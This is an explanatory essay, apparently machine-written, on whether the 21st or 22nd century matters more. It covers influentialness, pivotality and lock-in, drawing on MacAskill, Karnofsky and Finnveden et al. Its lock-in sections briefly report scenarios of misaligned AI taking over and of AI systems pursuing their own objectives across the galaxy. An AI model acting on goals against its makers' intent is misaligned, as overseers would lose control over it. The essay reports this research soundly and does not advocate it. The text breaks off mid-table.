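# Will the 22nd Century Matter More Than the 21st? The Most Important Century and the Idea of a Final Transition

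## The question and where it comes from

The philosopher Derek Parfit used the phrase "the hinge of history" for the period that shapes the rest of human history more than any other. The hinge of history claim is that we live in that period. People who accept the claim mostly think that humanity could soon destroy itself or make its values and institutions permanent. People who reject it expect later centuries to matter more, because later people will know more and have better tools. Comparing the 21st century with the 22nd is hard for both camps, because the two are so close that most reasons for thinking our era special apply to both.

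### Parfit and Sagan

Parfit made the claim three times in 31 years. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the part of moral theory about future generations is the most important, because the next few centuries will be the most important in human history. He gave something like a reason in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011). The discoveries of the last two centuries, he wrote, had made the world change faster than ever, and people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. He thought that if humanity acts wisely in the next few centuries, it will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread through the galaxy. In a talk at the Oxford Union in June 2015 he went further. He said it now seemed fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. In that case only humanity can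 start a galaxy-wide civilization that lasts for billions of years, and he warned that "we could blow it, we could end it."

The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) collected these remarks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and pointed out that Parfit hardly argues for them. Parfit only asserts the claim in the books. In the talk, he gives one short argument that a very large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, so the danger should fall once people have spread out. He spoke of "the next few centuries", which includes both the 21st and the 22nd, and he did not rank either above the other in any of the three statements.

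MacAskill believes that the astronomer Carl Sagan influenced Parfit here. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan imagined a history that might repeat itself on many worlds. Life forms slowly on a new planet, intelligence evolves, and then the intelligent creatures suddenly discover science and learn that it can save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations limit how they use this knowledge and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The phrase "time of perils" now refers to a limited period of unusually high extinction risk, after which the risk falls to a low level. In Sagan's account, the danger comes with a stage of development, so how long it lasts depends on how quickly a civilization learns restraint.

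The later debate uses two terms, existential risk and longtermism. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, which could happen even if people survive, for example under a tyranny that never ends. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are a main determinant of what we ought to do. The case for it rests largely on how many people could live in the future. Earth should stay habitable for something like a billion years, and MacAskill calculates that even with only a billion people per century, 10,000 trillion people would still be to come. If their lives count as much as ours, a small change in their prospects can outweigh a great deal that happens today.

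A longtermist can reject the hinge of history claim. They can consistently believe that the far future matters enormously and that people in some later century will have much better chances to affect it.

### From a remark to a debate

The modern argument started from that combination. On 3 September 2019 MacAskill, a founding figure of effective altruism (a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of time or money), published *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* on the movement's online forum. He had noticed that longtermists tended to accept the hinge of history claim as well. He guessed that many of those he knew would give more than a 30% chance that the present century is the most influential ever. His own figure was between 0.1% and 1%, though he admitted that it felt "very made-up and very unstable".

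He had two main reasons. First, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if ours happened to be the decisive century out of all those civilization might last. Second, people's knowledge of how to do good has been growing for centuries, so the best-placed people should come later. The post became the chapter on Parfit, which circulated as a working paper in 2020 and appeared in 2022 in a book on Parfit's legacy. Its conclusion is milder than one might expect from the numbers in the post. MacAskill grants that our time may be unusually influential, and even that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he doubts that they are alive now.

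Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill was addressing a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will live after us. For Parfit, the hinge is decisive because nobody knows whether there will be such people. The complaint seems fair as a reading of Parfit, though MacAskill had said that he was not trying to interpret him. A good argument against one version may therefore not refute the other.

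Between the post and the published chapter, the other side got its fullest statement. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Most Important Century* (2021), a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky had been sceptical for years, mainly because the idea sounded too wild to be true. His version rests on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. More exactly, he has in mind AI that can automate scientific and technological progress itself. The argument goes roughly like this:

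1. Humanity, or some digital descendant of it, may eventually build a stable civilization across the galaxy. Karnofsky gives more than 50% to the possibilities on which this never happens, but thinks it would take "wild" confidence to rule it out.
2. No other species appears to have done it in the 13.8 billion years or so since the universe began. If humanity does, everyone alive today comes extremely early in the story.
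3. Economic growth cannot continue at its present rate for long. The usual measure is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. If it grew by 2% a year, then in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size, and our galaxy probably has fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms.
4. Before growth slows down, it could speed up a great deal. For most of history more resources meant more people, more people meant more ideas, and more ideas meant more resources. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when growing wealth stopped producing larger populations. AI that has ideas of its own would close it again, because more resources would pay for more AI.
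5. AI of this kind will probably arrive in this century. Writing in 2021, Karnofsky put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.
6. Humans as we know them might then stop being the main force in world events. Whatever replaced them could create civilizations stable enough to last for billions of years, which would make this century the last chance to influence how the change happens.

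Karnofsky finds it very unclear whether any of this would be good, and argues that it could go in many different ways.

The steps are not equally strong. The third is close to arithmetic, and *This Can't Go On* takes the calculation from an earlier one on the blog Overcoming Bias. A critic could reply that economic value need not depend on atoms. Karnofsky allows that technology might conceivably support several of today's world economies per atom, but he would not bet on it. The fifth step is a forecast on a subject that, as he says, has no established field of experts. The sixth looks weakest, and Karnofsky names it as a weak point in supplements to the series, along with the question of how complete the automation would have to be.

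The first two steps also help less than they seem to in choosing between the two centuries. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky considers a "conservative" reader who expects the same galactic future, only 100,000 years from now. On a timeline of the galaxy's whole history, the gap between their dates is less than a pixel wide. Karnofsky concludes, correctly, that we live in an extraordinary era on either view. But the 21st and 22nd centuries also fall within a single pixel, and only the fourth, fifth and sixth steps could distinguish them.

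MacAskill has since moved a good part of the way towards Karnofsky's view. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, he said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He gave two reasons. First, in his informal comparison, people who reason from the detailed workings of a case had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI than people who extend broad historical trends. Second, investment in AI was growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once and makes the years in which it happens special. This second reason at least partly answers the argument from coincidence. He did not return in that answer to the argument that later people will know more.

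Opinion about AI timelines has shifted back and forth since then. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a wave of scepticism in the second half of 2025, followed by a sudden reversal in early 2026, when many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities.

### Three pictures of the next few centuries

In the first picture, a final transition is close. After such a transition, the broad course of the future is settled and no later period can alter it much. MacAskill associates the starkest version with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI. They describe an AI system that repeatedly improves its own intelligence and, within days or weeks, perhaps surpasses all of humanity combined. The goals of whoever controls it, or its own goals if nobody does, then decide what happens to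 the accessible universe. Bostrom called this "probably the last challenge we will ever face". Karnofsky's version is less specific about the mechanism and the speed, and allows for a world run by digital people (conscious minds that exist as software) rather than by a single machine. In either version, if the transition comes before 2100, people in the 22nd century live with the result and can do little to change it.

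The second picture puts us near the beginning. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium, and considered slavery natural. MacAskill suspects that our descendants will see us in much the same way as we see that European. Large events would still lie ahead. His forum post suggests, for example, a last world war that leaves a single global culture, the founding of a world government, and the first settlement of other solar systems. A person who holds this view can accept that transformative AI will arrive this century, as long as they deny that it will be the last change of its size. Parfit can be cited in support of this view too. He ended *Reasons and Persons* by saying that non-religious ethics is at a very early stage and that nobody can predict how it will develop. MacAskill notes that this is hard to reconcile with the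 idea that the decisive moment has already come.

A third possibility, which gets less attention, is that growth may slow down and no decisive century will come soon. According to 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century*, the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history, and it has grown by more than 2% a year only since about 1800. MacAskill calls the last 250 years a historical anomaly. He cites evidence that growth in the richest economies is already slowing, and population forecasts that point to slow or even negative growth by the end of this century. Humanity might then stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years.

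Physical limits also suggest that growth cannot continue forever. Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth* reports a calculation that if energy use rose by 2.3% a year, solar panels would have to cover all of Earth's land in less than 350 years, and after about 2,500 years even the output of every star in the galaxy would not be enough. Nobody in the debate really disputes that growth must end, so the disagreement is over whether another burst of growth comes first.

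If it does not, the 21st and 22nd centuries might not differ much. Both would still be historically unusual, since a slowdown from here would put us near the fastest growth there will ever be. A time of perils could also continue through a long stagnation, because nuclear weapons are as dangerous in a stagnant economy as in a booming one.

### Acting now or saving for later

MacAskill's interest in the question is practical. A person who wants to help the long-run future can spend money now, or invest it and pass it to someone who will spend it later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 130-fold in 100 years and about 17,000-fold in 200. If the return is one percentage point above the growth of the world economy, the invested money's share of the economy also becomes seven times as large over 200 years. A donor who spends today instead of investing until the 2120s therefore needs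 some reason to think that one dollar does more good now than 130 dollars will do then, such as the present being exceptionally influential.

The choice affects work as well as money. If the decisive time is now, the obvious priorities are lowering the risk of extinction and making sure advanced AI goes well. If it is further off, MacAskill thinks saving money, recruiting more people to the cause, and research in moral philosophy and the social sciences look better.

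Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was making very large decisions about money and talent based on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century. People disagree about how probable the hypothesis must be to justify such decisions. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that even a 0.1% chance might be enough to justify putting significant resources into whatever would be best if the claim were true. Karnofsky was not sure that odds that low would justify much, and he defended the decisions by arguing that the real chance was far higher.

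## What it means for one century to matter more than another

How likely the hypothesis is depends on what "important" means, and the people in this debate use the word in several ways. Mogensen ends his reply to MacAskill by asking for "greater conceptual clarity" before anything else, and adds that the writers MacAskill criticises are even less clear than MacAskill.

Short definitions don't help much. *Hinge of history*, the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on the subject, describes the hinge as a time when humanity has disproportionate influence over the long-term future. This could mean that what humanity as a whole does at that time matters a lot, or that one person with a little money could do an unusual amount of good then. A crowded century might fit only the first reading, because each person's influence would be small among billions of others.

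A century could matter more than another in at least four senses, and the same century can rank first in one sense and low in another. More might change in it. It might contain more good or more bad. The long-run outcome might depend more on what happens in it, which is its pivotality. Or the people alive in it might be able to do more good with their resources, which is roughly its influentialness.

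### Change and value

Karnofsky sometimes bases his argument on how much changes in a period. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, his summary of the argument, he writes that the few million years since our species began were more eventful than the several billion before them, and that the last few hundred years were more eventful than the previous several million. If AI speeds up change again, the next few decades could be the most eventful of all.

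Karnofsky does not say how to count events, and the result can depend on the method. If an economy grows from 1 to 2 and later from 100 to 110, the first change is larger in proportion, but the second is ten times larger in absolute terms. Large changes may also have little lasting effect. An empire may conquer a continent and collapse within a century, and the world 500 years later may be much as it would have been anyway. Karnofsky seems aware of this, since he says he doesn't just mean that significant events are going to occur.

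The second sense concerns the value of what happens during the century, regardless of its later effects. Parfit used it in his 2015 talk when he called the twentieth century "the best and worst of all centuries so far". He had just said that we live in the most critical part of human history, so he evidently took the two judgments to be separate. The remark also makes sense only if good and bad are counted separately, since a century with a great deal of both could be quite ordinary on balance.

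If humanity ever spreads through the galaxy, neither the 21st century nor the 22nd could be the best or the worst century, because later centuries would contain far more people. MacAskill imagines people settling 0.1% of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with about a billion people per century around each. That makes 10<sup>17</sup> people in a single century, about ten million times as many as live in a century now. If someone expects a future like that and still calls our own time the most important ever, they must mean something other than the value our century contains.

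### Pivotality

A century is pivotal to the extent that the long-run outcome depends on what happens in it, whether or not anyone alive at the time knows it. MacAskill gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape humanity's entire future but had no way of knowing it. He says this person would have lived at an unusually pivotal time, but not a particularly influential one.

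Pivotality is harder to measure than it looks. Every future still possible in 2101 was already possible in 2001, so the range of possible futures never grows. If we measured a century's pivotality by the width of that range at its start, no century could be more pivotal than an earlier one, and the dawn of the species would rank highest.

A better measure is how much the century narrows the range of possible outcomes. Suppose we could score the whole future from 0 to 100, and that in 2001 any score was still possible. Suppose also that by 2101 only a 20-point range will remain possible, and that events in the 21st century will determine which one. The 21st century would then have ruled out 80 points, and all later centuries together could rule out at most 20.

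This measure also deals with an occasional complaint about the debate, that every century is the most important one for the centuries that follow it. Later centuries all depend on earlier ones, but a century can pass without closing off many possibilities.

Chance events pose a harder problem. A storm in the year 1000 may have changed who met whom, and so who was born, and perhaps who will one day build advanced AI. In a footnote, Karnofsky grants that the actions of past centuries had ripple effects that will influence the future, but replies that these were highly chaotic and unpredictable compared with the effects of actions taken close to a transition. That is a good reply if the question is what people can achieve on purpose, but it doesn't show that the year 1000 was less pivotal, because an accident can change the outcome as much as a plan can.

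C. S. Lewis described an extreme case in *The Abolition of Man*, which MacAskill quotes in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Each generation has power over its successors, Lewis wrote, and each also resists the power of its predecessors to the extent that it changes what they left and rebels against tradition. If one generation ever gained the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone who lived afterwards would be weaker. Lewis therefore pictured "one dominant age" that resists all earlier ages and dominates all later ones, and he supposed, for illustration, that it would come in the hundredth century AD. On this picture, the most pivotal century must both resist its predecessors and dominate its successors. The 21st century might shape the 22nd heavily and still not be the most pivotal, if people in the 22nd manage to overcome that influence and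 then control everyone after them.

### MacAskill's definition of influentialness

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected amount of good a person can do then by spending one unit of resources directly rather than investing it. The expected amount is the average of the possible amounts, weighted by their probabilities. He uses "the hinge of history claim" to mean that no other time is as influential as ours.

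In 2019 he had said that one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second, provided the recipient spends it on direct work. He needed a unit that would make sense in any era, and suggested one megajoule of stored, usable energy, which could be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

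The economist Philip Trammell has a model of when to give, and MacAskill uses it to make the idea more exact. The good that a donor does at a given time depends on three things: how much the donor spends, how quickly the returns to spending diminish, and a scale factor for how good the opportunities are at that time. Trammell uses a standard form for diminishing returns, so that spending an amount x at time t does

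a<sub>t</sub> × x<sup>1−η</sup> / (1 − η)

units of expected good, where η (which can't equal 1 in this formula) sets how fast the returns fall. If η is one half, a donor has to spend four times as much to do twice as much good. Influentialness is the scale factor a<sub>t</sub>. A rich century could therefore do far more good in total than a poor one and still be the less influential of the two.

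A century's influentialness is different from how big a deal it is. MacAskill points out that the 20th century may have been a bigger deal than the 17th, but only about a fifth as many people were alive in the 17th century, so one altruist could perhaps have had more direct impact then.

The definition also concerns what a person could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who foresaw Hitler's crimes and could have talked him out of a political career, but chose not to. This person still counts as highly influential, even though they didn't change history, because they had the opportunity and knew it.

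The hunter-gatherer lacked that knowledge, so by the same definition they were not influential. MacAskill acknowledges that he is combining two ideas, how pivotal a moment is and how much people can do about it. Our century could therefore fall short either because it offers no unusually good opportunities or because people understand too little to use the ones it offers. Even when someone understands the opportunities, most people may be unable to reach them. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the rural Central African Republic, for whom it makes no difference how influential the present is. Strictly speaking, then, influentialness is a property of a particular person at a particular time, not of a century.

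Less intuitively, MacAskill says that when we estimate how much good other people can expect to do, we should use our own probabilities and not theirs. He thinks of people we might pass resources to as machines for converting those resources into good outcomes. Suppose you have a 60% chance of making the right decision, which is worth 1 unit of value, and somebody in the future would have an 80% chance. You should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to hand the decision over to them. The same reasoning applies if the options may change. If your best option is worth 1 unit, and a future person has an even chance of an option worth 2 units or one worth half a unit, their expected value is 1.25 units and you should pass your resources on. If their chance of the better option is only 10%, their expected value is 0.65 units and you should use the resources yourself.

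Mogensen objects that, by our probabilities, the hunter-gatherer should still count as very influential. We know that one of their options would have shaped the whole human future, so they could have done an enormous amount of expected good, even without knowing it. Mistaken moral beliefs raise the same problem, because bad values make a person less likely to choose the best option without making that option any worse.

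He also offers a repair, which he credits to a referee and to Ben Eggleston. We suppose that the person had tried to do the most good, work out what they would have chosen given their own factual and moral beliefs, and then use our beliefs to judge how good that choice was. This gives the right answer in both of MacAskill's examples. If both people had tried to do good, the hunter-gatherer would still have missed the crucial option, while the person in 1910 would have steered Hitler away from politics. Mogensen has deeper doubts about the distinction between direct spending and investment, but they matter mainly for the argument that later generations will have more influence.

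MacAskill chose this meaning of "important", out of several possible ones, to help decide whether to give now or save. He thinks it hardly matters for that decision whether the most influential time is one century or a thousand years away. If the 22nd century is more influential than the 21st, a donor today has a reason to wait, even if both are far more influential than any later time.

### Karnofsky's two senses

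In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky gives his phrase two meanings. In the first, the 21st century is the most important of all time for humanity because it is when humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. Civilization might end, or it might change so much that people like us no longer exist or make up only a tiny part of the population.

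He describes two ways the second of these could happen. If people develop digital people, the first of them could quickly make many copies of themselves, who would live and work too fast for ordinary humans to keep up. The choice of who they are and what virtual conditions they start in could then matter permanently. If AI systems instead spread across the galaxy in pursuit of their own objectives, anything like humans might permanently lose the chance to be the main force. In both cases, this century would be the best chance humans will ever have to influence what comes after them.

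This first meaning applies to one species at a time. Karnofsky notes that the most important century for chimpanzees may have been a past one, perhaps when humans were emerging, and that the most important century for whatever comes after humans may be in the future. So the 21st century could be the most important in this sense even if the digital people of the 2100s have far more power over the long-run future than anyone alive today. This meaning is close to pivotality, but it counts only the opportunities of present-day humans.

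In the second sense, this would be the most important century for all intelligent life in our galaxy. For that to be true, enough of the values of a stable, galaxy-wide civilization would have to become fixed before the century ends. Karnofsky thinks this claim has higher stakes than the first but is only half as likely to be true.

Critics of the series complain that neither meaning is precise enough to test. To show that one century is the most important, an author needs either a quantity that can rank centuries or a condition that the winner must meet, and should be able to state it without mentioning what is special about this century. Karnofsky's first meaning includes the reason this century might matter most ("due to the transition") but gives no way to rank the others. The word "could" also leaves the probability open, although Karnofsky gives rough figures elsewhere. Many people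 can accept a vague claim even though they would reject each of the precise claims it might stand for.

Karnofsky chose the phrase "most important century" largely "as a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem to be". His main aim was to draw attention to the prospect of AI that automates science and leads to a radically unfamiliar future. He would still consider the general idea of the series importantly right if the phrase proved false, for example because something even more remarkable happens five billion years from now. When a commenter preferred milder wording, he answered that "extraordinarily important century" does not convey how strong the claim is.

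The critics seem to be right that the phrase "most important century" is a slogan that readers can't check, since it may be false without damaging the argument. But the criticism goes too far if it covers all the claims behind the phrase. Whether humans as we know them will still be the main force in world events in 2101 is a fairly definite question that people alive then should be able to answer. Calling the 21st century the *most* important also requires comparing it with other centuries, which Karnofsky mostly doesn't do. He may not need to if the purpose is to get people to pay attention to AI, but a donor choosing between the 2020s and the 2120s does need that comparison.

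### Is a century the right unit?

Karnofsky also points out that many such claims could be true at the same time. A talking bacterium at the dawn of life could have called the next five billion years the most important ever, because complex animals would develop from bacteria in that time. An early animal could have said the same of its eon, which would produce humans, and a person alive during the Scientific Revolution could have said it of their millennium. If AI leads to a civilization of digital people around 2080, one of them might say they live in the most important decade, and more advanced digital people might soon say they live in the most important day.

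These claims are compatible because each one compares a period only with others of the same length. An exceptional day can fall within an exceptional decade, which can fall within an exceptional millennium. This nesting is most likely when most of what matters happens in one burst, because the most important period of each length will then tend to include the burst. Otherwise, the most important decade may fall outside the most important century, since a century with a steady run of fairly important decades could matter more than the one containing that decade.

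None of this helps with the 21st and 22nd centuries, which have the same length and don't overlap. One of them must matter more unless they tie. But the example does raise doubt about whether it makes sense to compare calendar centuries. Karnofsky suggests that a decade might feel to a digital person the way a century or longer feels to us. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, or nearly three times in a century. An economy that doubled every year would double three times in three years. If the pace of change rises that much, the 22nd century may contain more history than the whole period from the Stone Age to the present, and comparing it with the 21st would be badly lopsided.

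A speed-up could also favour the earlier century. Karnofsky suggests that AI which automates science could make this century as eventful as many ordinary centuries put together. Even if later revolutions are as important as the arrival of AI, a large share of them might then happen in the same century. Which century matters more would then depend heavily on when the acceleration begins, even if the same events happen in the same order. If it begins in 2040, the 21st century may contain most of them, but if it begins in 2095, most will probably fall in the 22nd.

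Someone deciding what to do today would more naturally compare the coming decades with the period after them, or one person's working life with the lives of their successors. MacAskill comes closer to this when he discusses particular people at particular times. The calendar century is a convenient label, and AI forecasts often use 2100 as a cut-off, but the arguments don't depend on that year.

### A transition in 2080

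Suppose AI transforms the world in 2080. The population grows from about 6 billion in 2001 to 10 billion in 2080, then to a trillion by the end of the century, nearly all of them digital people. It reaches ten trillion by 2150 and stays there.

The 21st century brings more change in proportional terms, since the population grows more than 150-fold in it and only tenfold in the 22nd, although the 22nd adds more people, nine trillion compared with one trillion. The proportional measure seems closer to what people mean by a century of great change, and humans also stop running the world in the 21st century.

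The 22nd century matters far more than the 21st if we measure by the amount of good or bad in each. Even on generous assumptions, people live fewer than 21 trillion years in total during the 21st century, almost all of them after 2080, compared with at least 100 trillion during the 22nd. That makes the 22nd century much better than the 21st if those lives are happy, or much worse if most of them are miserable.

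The facts given so far don't settle which century is more pivotal. If whoever builds the AI in 2080 also fixes the values of the civilization that follows, perhaps only 10 points on the 100-point scale are still open by 2101. The 21st century has then closed off 90 and is the more pivotal one, even though far more people live in the 22nd. But the new civilization might still be arguing about its basic institutions in 2101, with 70 points open. If it agrees on a permanent constitution in 2150, and this closes off 60 of them, the 22nd century is twice as pivotal as the 21st, which closed off only 30, even though the arrival of AI was the more dramatic event.

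Influentialness also depends on knowledge. Suppose a unit of resources spent in the 2070s can shift the future by 10 units of value, but people understand AI so poorly that they have a 51% chance of shifting it in the right direction and a 49% chance of shifting it equally far in the wrong one. The expected gain is 0.2 units. In the 2120s the same resources can shift the future by only 1 unit, but people have an 80% chance of getting the direction right. The expected gain is then 0.6 units, which makes the 2120s three times as influential even though a tenth as much is at stake. If values became fixed in 2080, however, people in the 2120s might be able to shift the future by only a hundredth of a unit. Their expected gain would fall to 0.006 units, well below that of the 2070s despite their greater knowledge.

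If humans as we know them lose their leading role in 2080, the 21st century matters more in Karnofsky's first sense almost by definition, because they will never again have as good an opportunity to shape what follows. It matters more in his second sense only if enough of the future is already fixed by 2100, which we can't infer from the date AI arrives.

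## What would make a transition final

A final transition has to meet three conditions. It must fix something that was open before, later events must be very unlikely to undo it, and whatever it fixes must govern most of the future.

A change can meet two of these conditions and still be far from final. Christian Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground. It will probably still be there in a million years, and it wouldn't have been there otherwise, but it makes no difference to anyone. A world government could control almost everything people care about but collapse after 80 years. If every advanced civilization ends up with the same values whatever it does, no century can determine those values.

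The fullest study of the subject is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They compare five views of the long-run future. On three of them, the outcome is basically determined already: humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years, or competition drives our descendants towards maximal reproduction, or moral reflection brings everyone to the same goal. On the fourth, the future will never become predictable. They defend the fifth, which is the only one that leaves much room for a final transition. On this view, people could stabilise society for millions or trillions of years in many different forms, and early events decide which form it takes.

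They define the lock-in of a feature as the point when notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run gives way to a much smaller set of likely possibilities. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change. His description is flawed because it depends on who has which options. If a ruler shapes society as they like forever, they could change it at any time, so it would not count as locked in under Ord's description even though they never will change it.

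The newer definition also has a drawback. It sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty, so finality is a matter of degree. On the 100-point scale for the future, a transition that leaves 5 points open is more final than one that leaves 40 open.

### Extinction, values and power

MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, that human extinction is less final than it looks. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilization while Earth remains habitable. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Together, these estimates leave roughly a 25% chance that the region stays empty. Extinction would be final for humanity, but it would mostly change who lives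 here. How much that matters depends on whether the replacements would be any worse than us.

Values are locked in when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely to move outside it. Governments and borders could still change. MacAskill thinks value lock-in matters much more than whether a particular person or regime survives, and he counts a method for revising one's values as a value too.

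Lock-in of power is different because the people who hold power may change their minds. A dictator who rules forever might reflect for a thousand years and then hand power back. MacAskill grants this but doesn't find it very reassuring. Dictators usually want to keep their power, nobody can make them listen to opposing arguments, and the people most likely to become dictators are also more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. Permanent power fixes the outcome only if the ruler's aims are unlikely to change. Either way, what everyone else wants for the future depends on one person's consent.

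Partial lock-in fixes some features of the future and leaves others open. For example, the world might permanently ban a type of weapon but continue to debate everything else. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) also allows for lasting changes that are not lock-in, such as the elimination of all disease, which would make every later century better but leave politics and values as open as before.

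MacAskill estimates overall that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI taking over. The figure could mean that this century is certain to settle a fair amount, or that it has a one-in-three chance of settling everything. Karnofsky's estimate is closer to the second case. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, he gives at least a 25% chance of a lock-in that matters for the whole galaxy, if AI that automates science arrives this century.

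### Why farming and industry were not final

The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed almost everything about how people live, and humanity has never reversed either. Returning to hunting and gathering now would cause mass starvation. Farming therefore made one change permanent, but not much of what followed depended on that change. According to Finnveden and colleagues, farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. If that shift towards hierarchy had been final, there would be no modern democracies. The industrial revolution didn't settle who would rule, what they would value or whether humanity would survive.

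Farming also fails because people in several parts of the world took it up independently, so if one group had never tried it, others still would have. An action makes a lasting difference only if the world would also have stayed in the other state without it, a condition Tarsney calls "complement persistence."

The effects of an old event can become permanent later. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have shaped the very long run. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive and gain power for over 250 years, and if the US leads in AI and builds those values into the institutions that follow, they could last far longer. Events in the 18th century would then be partly responsible for the result, although the arrival of AI would have made it permanent.

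No transition has been final so far, and a sceptic could reasonably expect this to continue. MacAskill responds by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. The comparison works only if something slows historical change as friction slows the ball. Anyone making the case has to identify what has kept societies changing and explain how technology could remove each cause.

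### How AI could make institutions permanent

Finnveden and colleagues mostly discuss what AGI would make feasible, and say much less about what people will choose to do with it.

The founders of institutions have never been able to tell later generations what they would have wanted in situations they didn't foresee. Writing helped, but nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology. An AGI could spend a long time learning what an institution's founders meant, including in unusual cases, and later generations could consult a stored copy of it. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means.

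The stored copy must also survive intact. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption between one check and the next. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority version, the chance of error falls to about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%, and it keeps falling exponentially as the number of copies grows. This calculation assumes that errors affect each copy independently. The copies therefore need to be far apart, so that a single disaster, such as a meteor strike, doesn't damage several at once.

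Goals are harder to preserve than data. An AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns might change what it wants, even if every bit of its memory is correct. An institution could guard against this by starting up fresh copies of the original AI for every important decision, giving them different accounts of the situation, and checking whether they agree. If some argument reliably changed the copies' values, the institution could forbid them to consider it, or even halt philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that these methods would practically eliminate drift, but they can't rule out every source of it.

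All of this depends on solving the alignment problem, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Lock-in might require solving only a fairly easy version of the problem, because the AI wouldn't have to be smarter than people or compete with systems built by less careful rivals. If people can't solve even that version and build powerful AI anyway, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to take over, so ordinary politics would probably not continue.

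The death of rulers is another source of change. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But ageing may matter less than these examples suggest. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, apparently because most lose power in other ways.

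Governments can fall when their supporters desert them. Every government so far has needed soldiers, police and officials who could refuse an order or join a coup. If loyal AI did all this work, refusal would no longer threaten the government, which could also assign an AI guard to watch each person. In 2022, $10 an hour rented about as much computing power as a human brain uses, or more. Guarding everyone would be expensive at that price but affordable in a much richer economy with cheaper computers.

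Ordinary people would lose their economic leverage at the same time. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, describes an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar was more hopeful that checks and balances could still work, for instance if several branches of government have access to the best AI systems.

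MacAskill adds that rulers may not need force if they can design their subjects. Most minds in such a world would probably be AIs, whose makers could choose what the AIs want. A population designed to love the regime wouldn't need surveillance. The same power could stop moral change in a free society if parents and companies gave each new generation the opinions of the present one.

Foreign enemies are the last major source of change. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It might be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone enforces. When an ordinary state goes bad, other states may invade it,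 its people can leave, and foreign examples can inspire reform. None of this would help in a bad singleton. Bostrom wrote that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control "might be perpetually stable".

A singleton would make a transition final only if its values were stable, since it could otherwise change course. *What is lock in* reports that Riedel once defined lock-in as an AGI singleton with stable values. A transition could also be final without a singleton. Two countries could build AI that enforces a treaty between them, or weapons technology might favour defenders so heavily that nobody can conquer anybody else.

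### The arithmetic of permanence

A transition can be permanent only if the yearly risk of reversal is very low, because small risks add up over time. If the chance of reversal is h each year, the chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−ht</sup> when h is small.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Survives 100 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives a million years | Survives a billion years |
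|---|---|---|---|---|
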